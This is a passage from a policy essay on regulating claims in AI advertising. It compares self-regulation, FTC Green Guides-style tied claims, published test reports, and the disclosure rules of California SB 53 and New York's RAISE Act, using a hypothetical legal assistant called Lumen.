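The weakness of such a standard is that companies must agree to it. According to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to regulate themselves and all fell short. EPIC campaigns for state AI laws, and its claim relies on a magazine's 2024 review. The pledges were also about safety in general, so they are only indirect evidence about advertising. Still, if developers can fall short of promises made at the White House, they can also ignore a recommendation about marketing.

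An industry seal of approval would need particular care. The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (the Green Guides, 2012) describes a hypothetical product with a "Certified Non-Toxic" seal. Outsiders hold most seats on the certifier's board, but industry members can veto changes to the standards. The agency considers the seal deceptive because buyers would think the certifier was independent. A "Verified Accurate" badge from a body in which AI developers held a veto would be deceptive for the same reason.

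Others see no need for a new standard. Raji and colleagues thought consumer law already covered products that do not work, and the FTC has brought its AI cases under a test from 1972. EPIC wants new laws, but it also publishes a guide for officials on using existing deception law against claims about chatbots' safety or capabilities. General law does not go out of date when the models change, whereas a statutory definition of "reasoning" might.

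This approach mainly burdens honest companies. DoNotPay, Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv all settled with the FTC, so a small firm has no ruling to consult on how much testing it needs before claiming that its model "reasons". A dishonest firm loses little by waiting for the FTC to act, since the agency often cannot collect money for a first offence.

### Published test reports

A company that has tested its product could publish the test. The report would give the version, the date, the questions or a sample of them, how people marked the answers, and the results, including the poor ones. Researchers at Google proposed something like this in 2019 under the name "model cards". The People-First bill applies the idea to harm by requiring providers to assess their chatbots for emotional dependence, compulsive use and risks such as suicide, using measures the attorney general sets, and to publish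 the findings every quarter.

Publishing the test report behind a claim lets rivals and journalists check the claim without a lawsuit, and it ties the figure to a particular version of the model. It adds little cost for a careful company, which keeps these records anyway. But few buyers will read the report, and a company can publish an accurate report while advertising with a misleading slogan. The reports would also have all the faults of benchmarks, including leaked questions and selective reporting.

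A test can also make a task seem legitimate when no product could perform it. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, calls such products "Impossible AI". One example is Faception, a company that claims to tell from a face whether someone is a terrorist and calls its method "objective like blood testing". Testing that product would require a set of faces with correct answers, and those answers would rest on the same false assumption as the product. Sharma wants regulators to ask whether a product can work before they ask whether it works fairly. A reporting rule should likewise reject scores for tasks that have no valid right answers.

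### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California already has a reporting rule for one subject, catastrophic risk. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Two parts of the law, as copied in AGORA's database under *California SB 53* (2025), concern what developers say.

The first part requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

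The other part bans frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

The ban is narrower than it looks:

- Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.
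- A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.
- Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million a violation. For the smallest company in the "large" category, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.
- The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer is subject to the ban on misleading statements about risk but not to the fine.

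Legislators amended the bill to add the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents. That standard is more lenient toward careless developers than California's, which requires honest statements to be reasonable too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. New York remains stricter in other ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days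 for most incidents in California, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

A LessWrong discussion, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the objection that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk encourages developers to stay silent, since a developer that says nothing can't mislead anyone. The objection is partly right. The required reports limit how quiet a large developer can be, but the ban gives an executive another reason to decline an interviewer's question about bioweapons. The good-faith exemption, which looks like a favour to industry, also keeps candid guesses lawful.

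Neither law would apply to Lumen, because its maker trains no frontier model and an assistant that is 94% accurate instead of 98% would not cause a deadly billion-dollar incident. But the laws show that a legislature can regulate false statements about a model's abilities without defining intelligence or banning any words.

### Understating what a model can do

Most advertising law is written for companies that exaggerate to increase sales. When an ability is dangerous, companies have an incentive to understate it instead. A developer misleads the public if it says its model cannot help anyone build a weapon after its own tests suggested otherwise. SB 53 covers such understatements as well as exaggerations.

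Understatement can be useful in ordinary business too. A company facing a lawsuit over bad advice may prefer to describe its product as a text predictor that nobody should have relied on. A company whose customers worry about the personal details it keeps may play down how much its assistant can infer from them. If Lumen could work out from a month of evening chats that a user was pregnant, "Lumen only knows what you tell it" would be a poor description, and some users would have said less had they known.

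A badly drafted rule could even require companies to understate what their models can do. The petition's disclaimer would tell buyers that the output involves no understanding. That is now false of the best models in the practical sense of "understanding", and a user who believed it might ignore a correct warning about a filing deadline.

The two kinds of error call for different tests. A buyer needs to know what the product does at its normal settings on the first try. Someone assessing danger needs to know the most a determined person could get out of it. Suppose a model gives usable help with a forbidden task in 5% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A report that the model fails 95% of the time would be true but badly misleading about this risk. A reporting standard should therefore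 require developers to state whether a figure measures normal use or the most a determined user could get and, for dangerous abilities, how hard the testers tried.

### Tying the general word to a fact

The FTC's Green Guides cover words similar to "smart" and "helpful", such as "eco-friendly". The FTC advises companies not to use "eco-friendly" on its own, but it accepts "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" on four conditions. The explanation must be clear and prominent, the product must be made almost entirely of recycled material, using that material must make the product better for the environment overall, and nothing else in the advertisement may mislead.

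The general word remains, but the fact beside it defines what it means. No regulator appears to have proposed a guide like this for AI, although many of the FTC's examples would apply to AI with little change.

| The FTC's example | What is wrong with it | An AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A rug with "50% more recycled content", up from 2% to 3% | True, but suggests a large gain | "Solves 50% more tenancy disputes", up from 2 in 100 to 3 |
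| An "eco-smart" mower that is 0.1% more fuel-efficient | The benefit is negligible | A "smarter" assistant that gained a tenth of a point on a test |
| "20% more recycled content" | More than the old product, or more than rivals? | "20% fewer mistakes" |
| "Less waste than the leading national brand", based on an old calculation | The comparison may have expired | "Beats the leading assistant", from before the leader's last update |

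The condition about overall benefit is the most useful one for AI, because developers can often improve one number by making another worse. Suppose a new version of Lumen declines 20 of the 200 test questions and gets 176 of the other 180 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 94% to almost 98%, and its wrong answers fall from 12 to 4. But it answers only 88% of all the questions correctly, down from 94%. Many tenants would prefer this version, because they would go to a lawyer after a refusal but might not after a wrong answer. The developer can fairly describe it as "more accurate" only if it reports the refusals beside that claim.

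A guide would be fairly easy to adopt. The FTC's Green Guides are not binding, and the agency must still prove deception in each case, so it could publish an AI version without the slow procedure for a formal rule. The drawback is that breaking a guide is not by itself grounds for refunds. States could fill that gap. California already makes misleading environmental claims unlawful and lets a company defend itself by showing that it followed the Green Guides. The same arrangement for AI would give companies a reason to follow the guide, since doing so would provide a safe harbour.

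A company making a tied claim will choose the most flattering fact available, so the guide would need to require the test report behind it. The agency would also have to find out what buyers take the words to mean, as it did for "green". In 2012 the FTC issued no specific guidance on "organic", "natural" or "sustainable", and "cares" may prove as difficult because no fact can support its literal meaning.

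### The designs applied to Lumen

The table assumes testing and the company's records have shown that the product is 94% accurate, that it uses a licensed model, and that contractors correct 12% of cases.

| Design | A. "Most helpful" | B. "Understands… reasons" | C. "98% accurate" | D. "Cares" | E. "Every case" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on words implying a mind | Allow | Stop | Allow | Stop | Allow |
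| Ban on professional terms | Allow | Allow | Reword if it implies a lawyer's work | Allow | Allow |
| Fixed notice | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow, with the notice | Allow |
| Self-regulation | Allow on its own | Reword if untested | Reword | Probably allow | Allow; aimed at investors, so outside NAD's usual work |
| No new rule | Allow on its own | Allow if tested | Stop, if someone sues | Allow, except perhaps to lonely users | Stop, if someone sues |
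| Published test report | Allow | Allow once tested | Reword to 94% | Allow | Reword to 88% |
| Tied claims with a report | Stop without a comparison | Reword beside a test result | Reword to 94%, with the tenancy score | Reword as behaviour | Reword to 88%, and drop "our own" |

The ban on words implying a mind does worst because it blocks sentence B, part of which the company could prove, and allows C and E, which are false. Existing law catches both false sentences, but only after customers or investors have paid. Requiring tied claims backed by a report is the strictest design a company could realistically follow, since the company can print an honest version of every sentence except the boast.

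### The advertisement rewritten

Sentence A goes, because the company has no evidence that Lumen is more helpful than its rivals. To keep the verb in B, suppose the company collects 100 badly worded questions from customers, and lawyers find that Lumen answered the question the customer meant in 91 of them. "Reasons" has to wait for a test on problems that take several steps. The customer version could then read:

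> Lumen is an AI assistant for everyday legal questions. It is a computer program, not a person or a lawyer. It understands badly worded questions, and answered what the customer meant in 91 of 100. It got 188 of 200 new legal questions right (94%) without human correction, but only 41 of 50 on tenancy (82%), so we recommend getting advice before a hearing. Lumen asks about your day and remembers what you told it. It is for adults only. Contractors correct about 12 in every 100 cases, so a person may read what you write. We tested version 3 in November 2026, and the full results are on our website.

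"Understands" now applies only to "badly worded questions" and appears next to a result, so few readers will take it as a claim about a mind. For customers, whose interest in sentence E differs from investors', the line about contractors replaces it. Someone telling Lumen about a bad day would want to know that a stranger might read it. Investors would still get the longer version of sentence E, with its 88% rate.

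The new text is about three times as long as the original, which is a problem on a poster. The company could print "Lumen, an AI assistant for legal questions. 94% right in our test, 82% on tenancy" on the poster and leave the rest for the sign-up page, where people decide whether to pay.

A description that follows the standard is also a weaker sales pitch. A company that adopted the standard alone would advertise its 82% while a rival advertised the "most helpful AI ever made", and some customers would choose the rival. C&H made much the same complaint when it asked the FTC to let it make the same kind of claims about its sugar as its competitors. An honest advertiser therefore has a commercial reason to want the standard to bind the whole industry.
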